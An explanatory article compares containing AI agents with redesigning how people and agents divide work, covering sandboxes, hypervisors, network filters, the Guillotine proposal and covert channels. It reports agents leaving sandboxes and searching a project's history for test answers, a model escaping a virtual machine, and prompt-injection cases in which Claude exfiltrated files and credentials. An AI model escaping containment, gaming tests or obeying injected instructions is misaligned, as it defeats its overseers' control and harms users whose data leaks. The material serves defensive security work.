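# Containing capable AI systems or redesigning how people and AI divide work

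## Background: two ways to control a capable AI system

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent runs code, opens files, sends requests to other computers, and uses the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Companies use agents to write software, search records and handle correspondence. The access that lets an agent do this work also lets it do harm if it makes a mistake, is tricked by an outsider, or pursues its task in a way nobody wanted.

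People who deploy agents have two broad ways to limit that harm. Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Engineers contain an agent with boundaries, which are technical limits such as a sandbox (a closed-off area where a program runs without touching the rest of the computer), a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or a filter on network traffic. Task division means deciding which parts of a job the AI does and which parts people keep, so it changes the job itself, whereas containment can leave the job as it was. A third approach, which researchers call alignment, is training a model to behave well, and it may accompany either of the other two.

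More capable agents are harder to control, partly because they can do more damage and partly because their behavior is harder to anticipate. A weak model tends to misread a situation and make an obvious error, which a person or a simple rule can catch. A strong model errs less often, but according to *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article by Claude's developer, Anthropic, it is also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Without being asked to, Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Other companies have had worse incidents, such as the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, which Herrera (2026) mentions in *Microsoft AI chief*.

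Companies also give AI systems more access as the systems become more capable. A year before it wrote the article, Anthropic would have immediately rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now grants that level of access routinely because its developers get more done that way. The better an agent becomes, the more useful work a company loses by withholding permissions (rights to read, change or contact something) that the agent could use.

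### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. The average yearly loss is roughly the number of actions the agent takes in a year, times the chance that each one is harmful, times the damage each harmful action does.

According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of failure, while the blast radius has grown as models gain capability and access. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's blast radius too high for release.

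Training does not reduce the likelihood to zero, and a small chance grows with repetition. The same article gives figures for prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in material that the agent will read. On one benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. Attackers who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded in about 5 to 6% of cases. Training shapes what a model tends to do, but it does not limit the damage the model could do when that tendency fails.

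### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company pays 20,000 supplier invoices a year from an account holding $5 million, and hands the whole job to an AI agent. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by email and checks each one against the delivery record and the purchase order, which lists the goods ordered and the agreed price. It also updates bank details when a supplier writes to report a change, sends the payments and answers queries. A fraudster could forge a letter reporting new bank details, or hide instructions in an invoice. Even if nobody meant any harm, the agent could skip a check that was slowing the clearance of a backlog.

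Suppose one payment in 100,000 goes badly wrong, and that at worst such a failure empties the account. These figures are invented to illustrate what each approach changes. The company should then expect an average of 0.2 such failures and a loss of $1 million a year, with roughly an 18% chance of at least one failure in a given year.

Containment leaves the agent's job unchanged and restricts what the agent can reach. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and a network filter lets it contact only the mail server, the accounting system and a small payment service. The payment service holds the bank password, so the agent never has it. Anthropic explains that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether the cause is a careless user, the model or an attacker. The payment service also limits transfers to $50,000 a day, and the bank sets its own limit in case somebody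 misconfigures the first one. Engineers call these stacked boundaries "layers."

If somebody notices the trouble on the day it starts, the worst failure now costs $50,000 and the average yearly loss falls from $1 million to $10,000. The chance of a bad payment has hardly changed. A forged letter that changes a supplier's bank details, followed by an ordinary-looking payment of $3,000, passes all these limits because the boundary has to allow the agent to change details and pay invoices. A channel is any route, intended or not, by which information or effects pass through a boundary, and this agent cannot do its job without a channel that carries money.

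The second approach removes the boundaries and redesigns the job. The agent still reads and matches invoices, and it drafts a list of payments with discrepancies marked. Only a clerk may enter new suppliers or change bank details, and only after phoning the supplier on a number already on file. A finance officer reads the list and releases the money. This release is an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person allows it. The gate comes before the transfer because paying a fraudster is in practice an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. The agent keeps steps such as drafting, where people can correct its mistakes.

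If the officer catches nine bad payments in ten, the expected number of failures drops from 0.2 to 0.02 a year. Each failure still exposes the full $5 million, so the average loss drops to $100,000 a year. That result depends almost entirely on the officer's catch rate. After months of flawless lists, an officer may start to sign without reading because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If the officer catches only one bad payment in ten, the average loss rises to $900,000 a year.

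Containment therefore mainly limits the damage, and task division mainly reduces the likelihood of harm, though the two overlap. Taking an action away from the agent altogether, as with the bank details, also reduces the most damage the agent can do. Anthropic lists human approval, alongside containment, as a way to cap the blast radius. This seems slightly off, because approval makes a harmful payment less likely to go out but doesn't limit the size of one that gets through.

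The redesign also needs some containment. The company has to withdraw the agent's permission to change bank details, because if it only tells the agent to leave them alone, the division of work depends on the agent following that instruction.

With both approaches in place, the expected loss is 0.02 failures a year at $50,000 each, or $1,000 a year. That figure assumes that the limit and the officer fail independently. If the officer's login can both release payments and raise the daily limit, an agent that finds it in an email could get past both the approval gate and the limit. This is a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several layers or checks at once. Averages can also mislead because a company that loses its whole $5 million may not survive to benefit from the years without failures, so it has reason to cap the damage even where the chance looks negligible.

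### Where the two approaches come from

Containment began as a problem about ordinary software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure it would not pass the data to anyone else. Leaks are harder to notice than wrong results because they generally leave no sign. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would be enough to stop leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information out.

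The bill for the service can also leak information, because the program's owner receives a copy and its figures can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Lampson proposed letting the customer determine the bill, as in industrial purchase orders, where the buyer computes the price from the seller's published terms and the seller can refuse the order. The same approach works for the payments agent. If a person fixes the payee and the amount before any invoice arrives, and the payment service accepts nothing else, the agent has no discretion over either. This arrangement is both a boundary on the agent and a division of work between the agent and the person.

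Lampson's untrusted program leaks because its owner wrote it to leak. Researchers who worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, thought such a system might devise its own way out. The proposed remedy, called AI boxing, was to run the system on an isolated computer with very narrow input and output. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already argued in 1993 that this sort of confinement was intrinsically impractical. He compared the AI to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over enough years, he suggested, that person could surely come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to their own release.

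In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways to control an "Oracle AI", a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. An oracle is both confined to a box and given a very narrow job, so the proposal already combined the two approaches. The agents that companies now deploy are nearly the opposite, because companies want them to act in the world.

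Task division has an older and more practical source. At the end of the 1940s, American aviation authorities planning the future of air traffic control commissioned ten psychologists to work out what role people should have. The resulting report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), contains a list of eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. For example, computers already reasoned deductively faster and more accurately than people, but nobody had built a machine that reasoned inductively. Read literally, the list recommends automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the human operator. The psychologists were more careful than many later readers, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do.

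The aim in 1951 was a safe and efficient airway, not protection against the machine. If task division is used as a safety measure but each task goes to "whoever does it better", each advance in AI moves another part of the job from the person to the agent, and the control disappears just as the agent grows powerful. A company that keeps a person in charge of bank details needs a different reason, such as the harm from an error that nobody can reverse, and may have to keep to it even when the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerk. The foreword to Fitts also records a view relevant to approval gates, that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and so perhaps machines should do the monitoring. It treats this as a disputed point that research could settle.

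### The main positions

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is the best-known advocate of putting containment first. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) distinguishes containing a system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them). He wants both to be permanent, because a system that keeps improving itself will change after it is tested. The essay does not rank the two, but in a post on X, quoted in the news article *Microsoft AI CEO*, he wrote, "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely." His reason is that people cannot steer a system they cannot control.

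Suleyman puts containment first but does not treat it as sufficient. In December 2025 he promised to stop work on any system with the potential to "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that he called both containment and alignment "red lines" for release. His most recent statement, at the end of November 2026, goes further: "If we can't align it we should not build it," as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). On that view, a system whose aims nobody trusts should not be built, even if it could be well contained.

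Suleyman's "containment" is also broader than technical boundaries. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he defined it as always having the ability to slow down or completely stop any technology, at any stage of its development or use. Sandboxes are a small part of that. He also hopes to build systems that are specific to a domain, such as medical diagnosis, with real restrictions on their autonomy. Limiting systems this way is partly a decision about which work to give an AI, so it belongs as much to task division as to containment.

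Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, seek control through the way work is organised. Firms have long managed the risk of letting fallible and occasionally dishonest people handle money by splitting duties, limiting what any one employee may authorise and auditing the books. Much of this can also be applied to an AI agent. On this view, the main question about the payments agent is who may release money and on what evidence, and containing the model is only a detail of the answer. This approach places heavy demands on people, who have to check the work properly and accept the delay.

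Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives containment a smaller role. Bostrom groups boxing with other forms of "capability control" and holds that they can only supplement "motivation selection", the attempt to give a system goals compatible with human survival. Every limit has flaws, and a more intelligent system is better at finding them, so the protection weakens as the system becomes more dangerous. Lasting safety therefore has to come from the system's goals.

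Bostrom and Suleyman disagree less than the slogans suggest. Both want a system that is contained and aligned, and putting containment "first" can just mean that boundaries hold while researchers work on the system's goals. Their real disagreement could be over how long those boundaries will hold. Suleyman's order works if researchers can establish that a system's goals are sound before it can defeat its containment. Otherwise, the developer must rely on unverified goals or stop, as Suleyman says he would.

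## How containment layers work

What enforces a boundary largely determines how long it can hold against a capable agent. To do almost anything on a computer, an agent's code has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core program of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. Containment layers sit at different points between the agent's code and the things it could damage. Each layer relies on some software or hardware to work correctly, which engineers call the trusted computing base. "Trusted" means only that a flaw there can open the boundary, so a small trusted base is usually better than a large one.

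### From the program outward

The innermost layer is a process sandbox, a set of rules that the kernel applies to one program and to anything that program starts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for coding agents that run on a developer's computer. Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel a list of folders that the command may read or change, and a filter that rejects whole classes of system call. A supervisor program outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on details known only while the command runs, such as which computer a connection leads to. An agent confined this way cannot wipe the developer's home folder or read the keys stored there. It could still attack the kernel, which Wang and Zheng count among the parts they have to trust.

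On the test workstation, the sandbox starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for a common kind of container. This matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Checks during the run take longer if the checker runs outside the kernel. *SysComb* (2026) reports that going outside the kernel takes roughly 3 to 12 microseconds per system call, about 10 to 100 times as long as an unchecked call. A whole program slows down much less, because applications spend most of their time on other things. A more common problem is that a command fails because it needs a folder nobody listed as allowed.

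A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, as if it had a computer to itself. This keeps agents on one server from interfering with each other, and it takes little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that a container used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at peak, and that 512 of them took up 5% of one large server's memory. But all the containers share the host computer's kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one affects them all (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

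Google's gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a second, simplified kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the agent's system calls itself and passes on only a few. Some programs fail under gVisor because they need calls it doesn't support. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes reading files 20 to 40% slower. Users are unlikely to notice either delay, because the language model behind the agent takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

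A virtual machine goes further and gives the agent its own complete kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and simulates their disks, network cards and other devices. The trusted base is now the hypervisor and the processor features it uses. Firecracker, a minimal hypervisor, starts a machine in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. Most work then runs at close to normal speed, but *ParaCell* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 50% on programs that access widely scattered locations in memory.

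Ordinary hypervisors simulate many more devices than Firecracker does, and each device adds code that an agent can attack. In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that relying on an off-the-shelf virtual machine "won't work" (Schneier, 2026). He relayed the results of a test in which a model built for cybersecurity work repeatedly escaped from such a machine. The tester blamed the large amount of exposed code.

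A network filter controls where permitted network traffic goes, which none of these layers does. It is usually a separate program, called a proxy, that compares each outgoing connection with a list of allowed destinations. Its trusted base includes the list as well as the program. Wang and Zheng call filtering by address necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker may be reachable through the same address as a legitimate service. A filter can apply finer rules, such as allowing downloads from a site but not uploads, but it has to decrypt the traffic to do so, and the software inside the sandbox must first accept the filter's own security certificate. Somebody also has to maintain the list, and the agent can't reach a site until they add it.

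Credentials can also stay outside. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent holds only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host swaps in the real password or key when a request goes to exactly the right destination. The proxy blocks requests that send the placeholder anywhere else and removes the real value from replies. As with the bank password in the payments example, the agent can't steal the credential but can still misuse it. The proxy also becomes a more attractive target for attackers because it holds all the secrets.

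The outermost layer is physical isolation, a computer with no connection to anything else. Its trusted base is the hardware and the people who can enter the room. The machine runs at full speed, but a person has to carry every input in and every result out. That might suit an oracle that answers a few questions a day, but a payments agent could not send payments without a network connection.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

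Engineers follow old principles of computer security when they use these layers. One is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions its current task needs. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable with deletion switched off.

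The access an agent needs changes as it works, so the principle is hard to apply with fixed rules. Wang and Zheng give the example of a coding agent that needs the network to install software packages but not to run the tests that follow. Their system's supervisor can withdraw network access when the tests begin. A developer can also split a job into stages, so that one stage reads private data without network access and another uses the network but can read only the private data that the developer deliberately passes to it. The kernel enforces this division of work between programs.

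Complete mediation means that every effect an agent has on the outside world must pass a check. A single unchecked route defeats it, and so does a check at the wrong time. If a program can alter a request after the check, the system may carry out something nobody approved, so Wang and Zheng's supervisor copies the request, checks the copy and performs that copy. A check can also come too late. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to process a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so hostile settings could take effect before the user had agreed.

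The checker also has to be out of the agent's reach. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for this, prompted by incidents that led OpenAI to re-examine the security of its training platforms. The agent runs in one virtual machine, and the access rules, credentials and logs are kept in another. The processor hides each machine's memory from the other and from the host computer. The agent's machine has no network card or disk it can use independently, so every file operation and connection goes to the second machine, which checks it against the rules, performs it and records it. Even if the agent took over its own machine's kernel, it would therefore not gain control of the rules.

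The design still relies on the processor, its firmware and all the software in the checking machine being trustworthy. If the agent took over that machine as well, the rules would fail, but most of the evidence would survive because the logs go to an outside ledger where entries can be added but not changed. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with and without the second machine. The second machine increased time spent on the local computer by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but total time rose only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent mostly waits for its language model. The ledger added about another 4%. These figures come from a development board that imitates the necessary processor features, since no commercial chip had them yet, but they suggest that speed is a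 weak reason to keep the checker next to the agent.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes even stricter mediation for AI systems that might threaten humanity. It argues that an ordinary processor is unsuitable because the AI and the hypervisor share parts of the chip, through which traces of one program's activity can leak to another. The proposed design puts the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory, and no wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, read and alter its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power.

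To use a network or a disk, the model writes a request into a small shared area of memory and signals the hypervisor, which examines the request and operates the device itself. The model can never access a device directly, even where that would be faster. The hardware also prevents the model from creating or changing program code while running, in case it tries to improve itself. When the hypervisor contacts another computer, it discloses that the connection involves a potentially dangerous AI. It refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors so that contained models cannot work together.

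Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model communicates through monitored channels.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts those channels or records more of what passes through them.
3. Severed: the model has no channels but stays powered so that people can examine it.
4. Offline: the cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the cables in a way that people can reverse.
5. Decapitation: the machinery damages the cables, and somebody must replace them by hand.
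6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation.

Seven administrators control the restriction level, with five votes needed to relax it and three to tighten it. A model would therefore have to persuade five of them either to loosen its restrictions or to block a tightening. If the administrators' console and the hypervisor lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

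Mickens and colleagues have not built any of this. It would need new chips, and they want governments to require it by law for dangerous models, with inspectors checking the hardware in person. The design also does not specify how to tell when to raise the level. It relies on a "misbehavior detector", which is part of the trusted base but which the proposal treats as a black box. If the detector misses a harmful request, the hypervisor will carry it out.

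### Anthropic's three designs

Companies that sell agents cannot isolate them this strictly and still have a product. Anthropic's May 2026 account compares three designs that the company ships, each for a different kind of user.

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for the session, so Claude cannot keep a workspace from one session to the next. Claude has no access to the user's computer, so it cannot damage it or work on the files stored there. Most of the security work for this setup was conventional, such as protecting customers from one another.

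Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, with access to the developer's files and command line. At first it could read freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users soon paid less attention to these requests, so Anthropic added a process sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, but the design still depends on a user who can judge a command when asked. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can get a command run without the sandbox.

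Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to understand such commands. It uses a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user chooses to share, and the user's credentials stay outside. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the machine, and no component had the authority to grant an exception. But the product froze when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's control program outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the local tools that connect Claude to other software, partly because some of them must communicate with programs on the user's computer. Anthropic says that moving the control program had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still confines the code. Still, the virtual machine now contains less of the system than it did, for the sake of reliability and convenience.

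Isolation also hid the agent's activity from security teams. Many companies run software that monitors each computer for suspicious behavior, but Cowork appears in it as a single process whose internal activity can't be inspected. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Airlock's checking machine would restore some visibility because it records every file operation and connection, though not what the agent computes in between.

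The hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's system-call filter held in all three products. The failures were in parts Anthropic had written itself, most seriously the proxy that checked network destinations, which let files leave through an approved address. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself, since the standard components have survived years of attack by capable adversaries. That seems right as advice about hypervisors, but it is harder to follow for a proxy, because no standard component comes with the rules for what a particular product may do.

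### What a comparison of sandboxes found

A component may also have "held" because nobody has yet attacked it hard enough. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) looked for more direct evidence in five products that run AI-written code. Three use small virtual machines, one is gVisor, and one uses ordinary containers. The table gives results as of May 2026 for four of the six properties they studied.

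| Product and its engine | Type | Risky kernel features within reach (of 14) | Checks that leaked details of the host (of 28) | Published engine flaws in 24 months (escape-related) | State of the engine version supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Second kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| e2b (Firecracker) | Virtual machine | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | Virtual machine | 11 | 0 | 0 (0) | Updated every 1 to 3 months |
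| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | Virtual machine | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for over 471 days |
| daytona (runc) | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |

The risky features are parts of the kernel that earlier attacks have used. Being able to reach one does not mean an attack would work, and the study attempted no live exploits. It assumes one operator running hostile code on a private server and leaves out leaks through the processor hardware.

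The container did worst on leaks, as expected given its shared kernel. It also did badly on the fifth property, whether an operator can add further protections. Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that rules out four of the seven protections the study tried, and its code blocks another, while the virtual machines ruled out none.

The escape-related flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor all became public in 2026, and the first of them disproved the study's earlier assumption that Firecracker had none. Anthropic's "hardened" components therefore deserve only limited confidence. Andronchik and Lokhmakov read the zero for libkrun as a sign that nobody has looked, because they found no independent study of it and no public program of fuzzing (bombarding software with random inputs to expose flaws), the sixth property. Only gVisor had continuous public fuzzing.

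Maintenance mattered as much as design. The makers of the virtual-machine engines released fixes the same day they announced the flaws, but arrakis was still shipping a version from early 2025 that lacked fixes for two serious flaws. The product with the weakest type of isolation, daytona, was up to date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine the results into one ranking, because an operator worried about escapes needs different evidence from one worried about leaks. On resistance to escape alone, gVisor was the only product to qualify without caveats.

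### The arithmetic of layers

If any single layer can fail, the obvious remedy is to use several. Suppose an agent faces three layers and a serious attempt has a 1% chance of getting past each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats all three at once. Write p for the chance that a layer fails and β for the share of failures with a common cause. The chance that everything fails is approximately

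βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. That is about 500 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help. Halving the common share to 2.5% would halve the risk, to one in 4,000.

The Linux kernel is one such cause. An engineer who puts a process sandbox and a system-call filter inside a container may count three layers, but the same kernel enforces all of them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published flaws in that kernel over 24 months, compared with 11 across the five sandbox engines. A sandboxed program can reach only some of those flaws, but a single serious one within that group could defeat all three layers. A virtual machine is different because it has its own kernel, which handles the agent's system calls.

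Layers can fail together even if they share no component, because the same agent attacks all of them. Suppose that nine in ten attempts come from agents too weak to get past any layer, and the tenth comes from an agent that beats each layer 10% of the time. Each layer then fails in 1% of attempts overall. Multiplying that rate across three layers gives a one in a million chance of getting past all of them, but the actual chance is 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. A failure rate measured on weak agents is therefore a poor guide to how a stack of layers will perform against a strong one.

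### Software with a proof

The other way to reduce the risk is to make a layer less likely to fail. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program must do. A computer checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every case the specification describes, including those nobody has tested.

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) explains that its proof guarantees that the code correctly implements the specification. seL4 stays small by leaving complex jobs such as memory management to other programs, which the proof does not cover. According to the survey, the main drawback is that writing proofs by hand takes a great deal of work.

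Verified isolation reached a major commercial cloud in June 2026, when AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made its Nitro Isolation Engine available on all servers with its Graviton5 processors. The engine is a small program that only keeps virtual machines apart. According to PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, an outline of a conference tutorial, the engineers designed it for verification from the start and proved that it behaves as specified and isolates the machines. The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* puts the proof at more than 330,000 lines. Amazon's older hypervisor still creates and schedules the virtual machines, but the engine checks any action that involves them. This reduces the amount of code that has to be trusted, much as Airlock's separate checker does, but the engine also has a proof.

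AI has since made such proofs much easier to write. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) showed in July that a general coding agent can take a statement about systems software and write the whole proof. In September, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reported a proof covering all of xv6, a small MIT teaching operating system that was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days from the initial idea, including the time to build the necessary theory, and the proof covers the bytes of the compiled kernel. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, went further on a smaller budget. One researcher, using a few agents on consumer subscriptions, took five weeks to get from application code, through a verified compiler, to a processor design sent for manufacture.

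Nobody had to read the proofs in either project, because a checking program rejects any that are wrong. This removes much of the worry about letting an AI write them. It also weakens an old objection to designs like Guillotine, which is that formal verification takes so much labor. Mickens and colleagues described the work as notoriously labor-intensive when they called for a formally verified hypervisor in 2025. A teaching system is much simpler than a commercial hypervisor, though, so AI may save less labor on a commercial one.

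People still did much of the thinking. The xv6 researchers laid out the overall plan in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. *Pre-QED* (2026) observes that a proof is only as trustworthy as the specification it establishes. Anthropic's failed proxy, for example, correctly followed its rule to allow traffic to approved destinations, while files left for an attacker's account at one of them. The mistake was in the rule, so a proof that the proxy obeyed it would have succeeded.

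## The channels a contained system must keep

Removing an AI system's inputs and outputs, or leaving it switched off, seals it off completely but makes it useless. A useful system needs a task and data, and somebody has to receive the result, so its boundary must have channels. The payments agent has at least four: the emails it receives, the accounting records it reads and updates, the payments it sends and the replies it writes to suppliers. Stronger isolation doesn't close any of these, because the company opened them on purpose.

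### Approved destinations

The filter that failed in Claude Cowork had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. An outside party reported an attack in which Claude followed hidden instructions in a file in the user's shared folder and sent other files from the folder to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic says the data got out even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

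Anthropic had thought of its list as places Claude could safely contact. It now sees each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach through that address. The company in the payments example approves the mail server so that the agent can read invoices and answer queries. The server can also send attachments to anyone, so the company has approved that too, probably without meaning to.

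The fix was a new filter inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the token issued for that session, so a request made with an attacker's account fails. The filter has to be there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Such narrow rules take more work than a list of addresses, since somebody has to know what each service can do and update the rules as it changes.

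### Instructions from a deceived user

Channels also carry instructions into the system, and the most trusted channel is the user. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt came ready to paste in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Most of it described a routine task, but one step told Claude to send the employee's stored credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

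All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how often such tricks work in general. But the reason for the failure probably applies to other cases. The safeguards Anthropic built into the model depend largely on what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instruction themselves. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Asking the employee to approve each step might not have helped much, because the employee already believed the request was genuine.

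According to Anthropic, only limits on the environment would have worked. A network filter could have blocked the transfer whatever the reason for it, and a file boundary could have kept the credentials out of reach.

### Shared services, tools and memory

A boundary around one agent also depends on every service that the agent shares with other systems. Lampson's 1973 rule is that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. Companies find this hard to follow because internal services exist to connect things. After the exercise, staff at Anthropic posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. When somebody pointed out that some internal agents read the chat, the staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A shared service also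 played a part in the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Tools and connectors, the programs that link an agent to outside software, carry two risks. Their code may be malicious, and the content they return may contain instructions for the agent. Checking the code addresses only the first risk. A connector to a code-sharing site can pass every security check and still return a page where an attacker has written such instructions. A company can read a local tool's code and keep using the version it approved, but a tool that runs on someone else's server can change after approval.

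Anthropic therefore uses a small, fast model to check some tool results before the agent reads them. It accepts the delay because logs may not reveal an attack later. If a poisoned result leads the agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorized request.

An agent with broad permissions can also become a channel for its users. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, warns that such an agent both provides access to data and controls who may have it. A user may be able to persuade the agent to fetch records that the user has no right to.

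Stored memory connects an agent to its own later sessions. Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program keep nothing between calls, since otherwise it could collect a customer's data and hand it over when the program's owner called it. The temporary containers in claude.ai come close to meeting this requirement for the files they hold. Other products deliberately keep memory between sessions, because an agent that remembers a project is much more useful than one that starts afresh. If an injected instruction gets into the agent's notes or a saved folder, the agent reloads it at every start. Jenkins and colleagues add that an attacker who can alter an agent's memory can also mislead the people who rely on the agent. The bad entry may be difficult to delete once it is mixed in with other information the agent needs for its work.

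A second agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted material and passing on only structured facts, such as the supplier number, amount and date from an invoice. This narrows the channel a good deal, but a false amount in the right format would still get through. Anthropic also warns that the main agent may trust the report more than the raw material because it comes from another agent in the same system.

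### Covert channels

Lampson also described covert channels, which, unlike these routes, are not intended to carry information. A program that alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use changes the speed of the whole computer. Another program on the same machine can detect the change and read it as a signal. Other activity makes the signal noisy, but a suitable code can still carry the message reliably as long as the program has some effect on the speed, however small.

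Lampson distinguished covert channels from two other kinds. Storage channels use anything the confined program can write and an outsider can read, including indirect signals such as whether a file is in use. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill for its services. In these terms, Cowork's leak went through a legitimate channel. An agent that can upload whole files to an approved address doesn't need a covert channel, such as varying its disk activity to send a signal.

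Lampson's purchase-order scheme relies on a general remedy, which is to let the customer rather than the confined program determine what goes into every channel, legitimate or covert. The operating system has to enforce this for covert channels, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity until its behavior reveals nothing. Lampson admitted that this might be very inefficient. He also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

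The US Defense Department's "Orange Book", a set of criteria for secure computers from the 1980s, includes guidance on how fast a covert channel may leak data. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. It treats rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and advises that systems be able to audit channels that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

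Even a channel running at 1 bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day, or 10,800 bytes, which is around 1,800 words of plain English. The table compares the time needed to leak a 256-bit encryption key with that for the weights of a large AI model (the numbers that make up the trained model), assuming the weights take up one terabyte.

| Bits per second | Carried in a day | Time to leak the key | Time to leak the weights |
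|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,080 bytes | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 | 10,800 bytes | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
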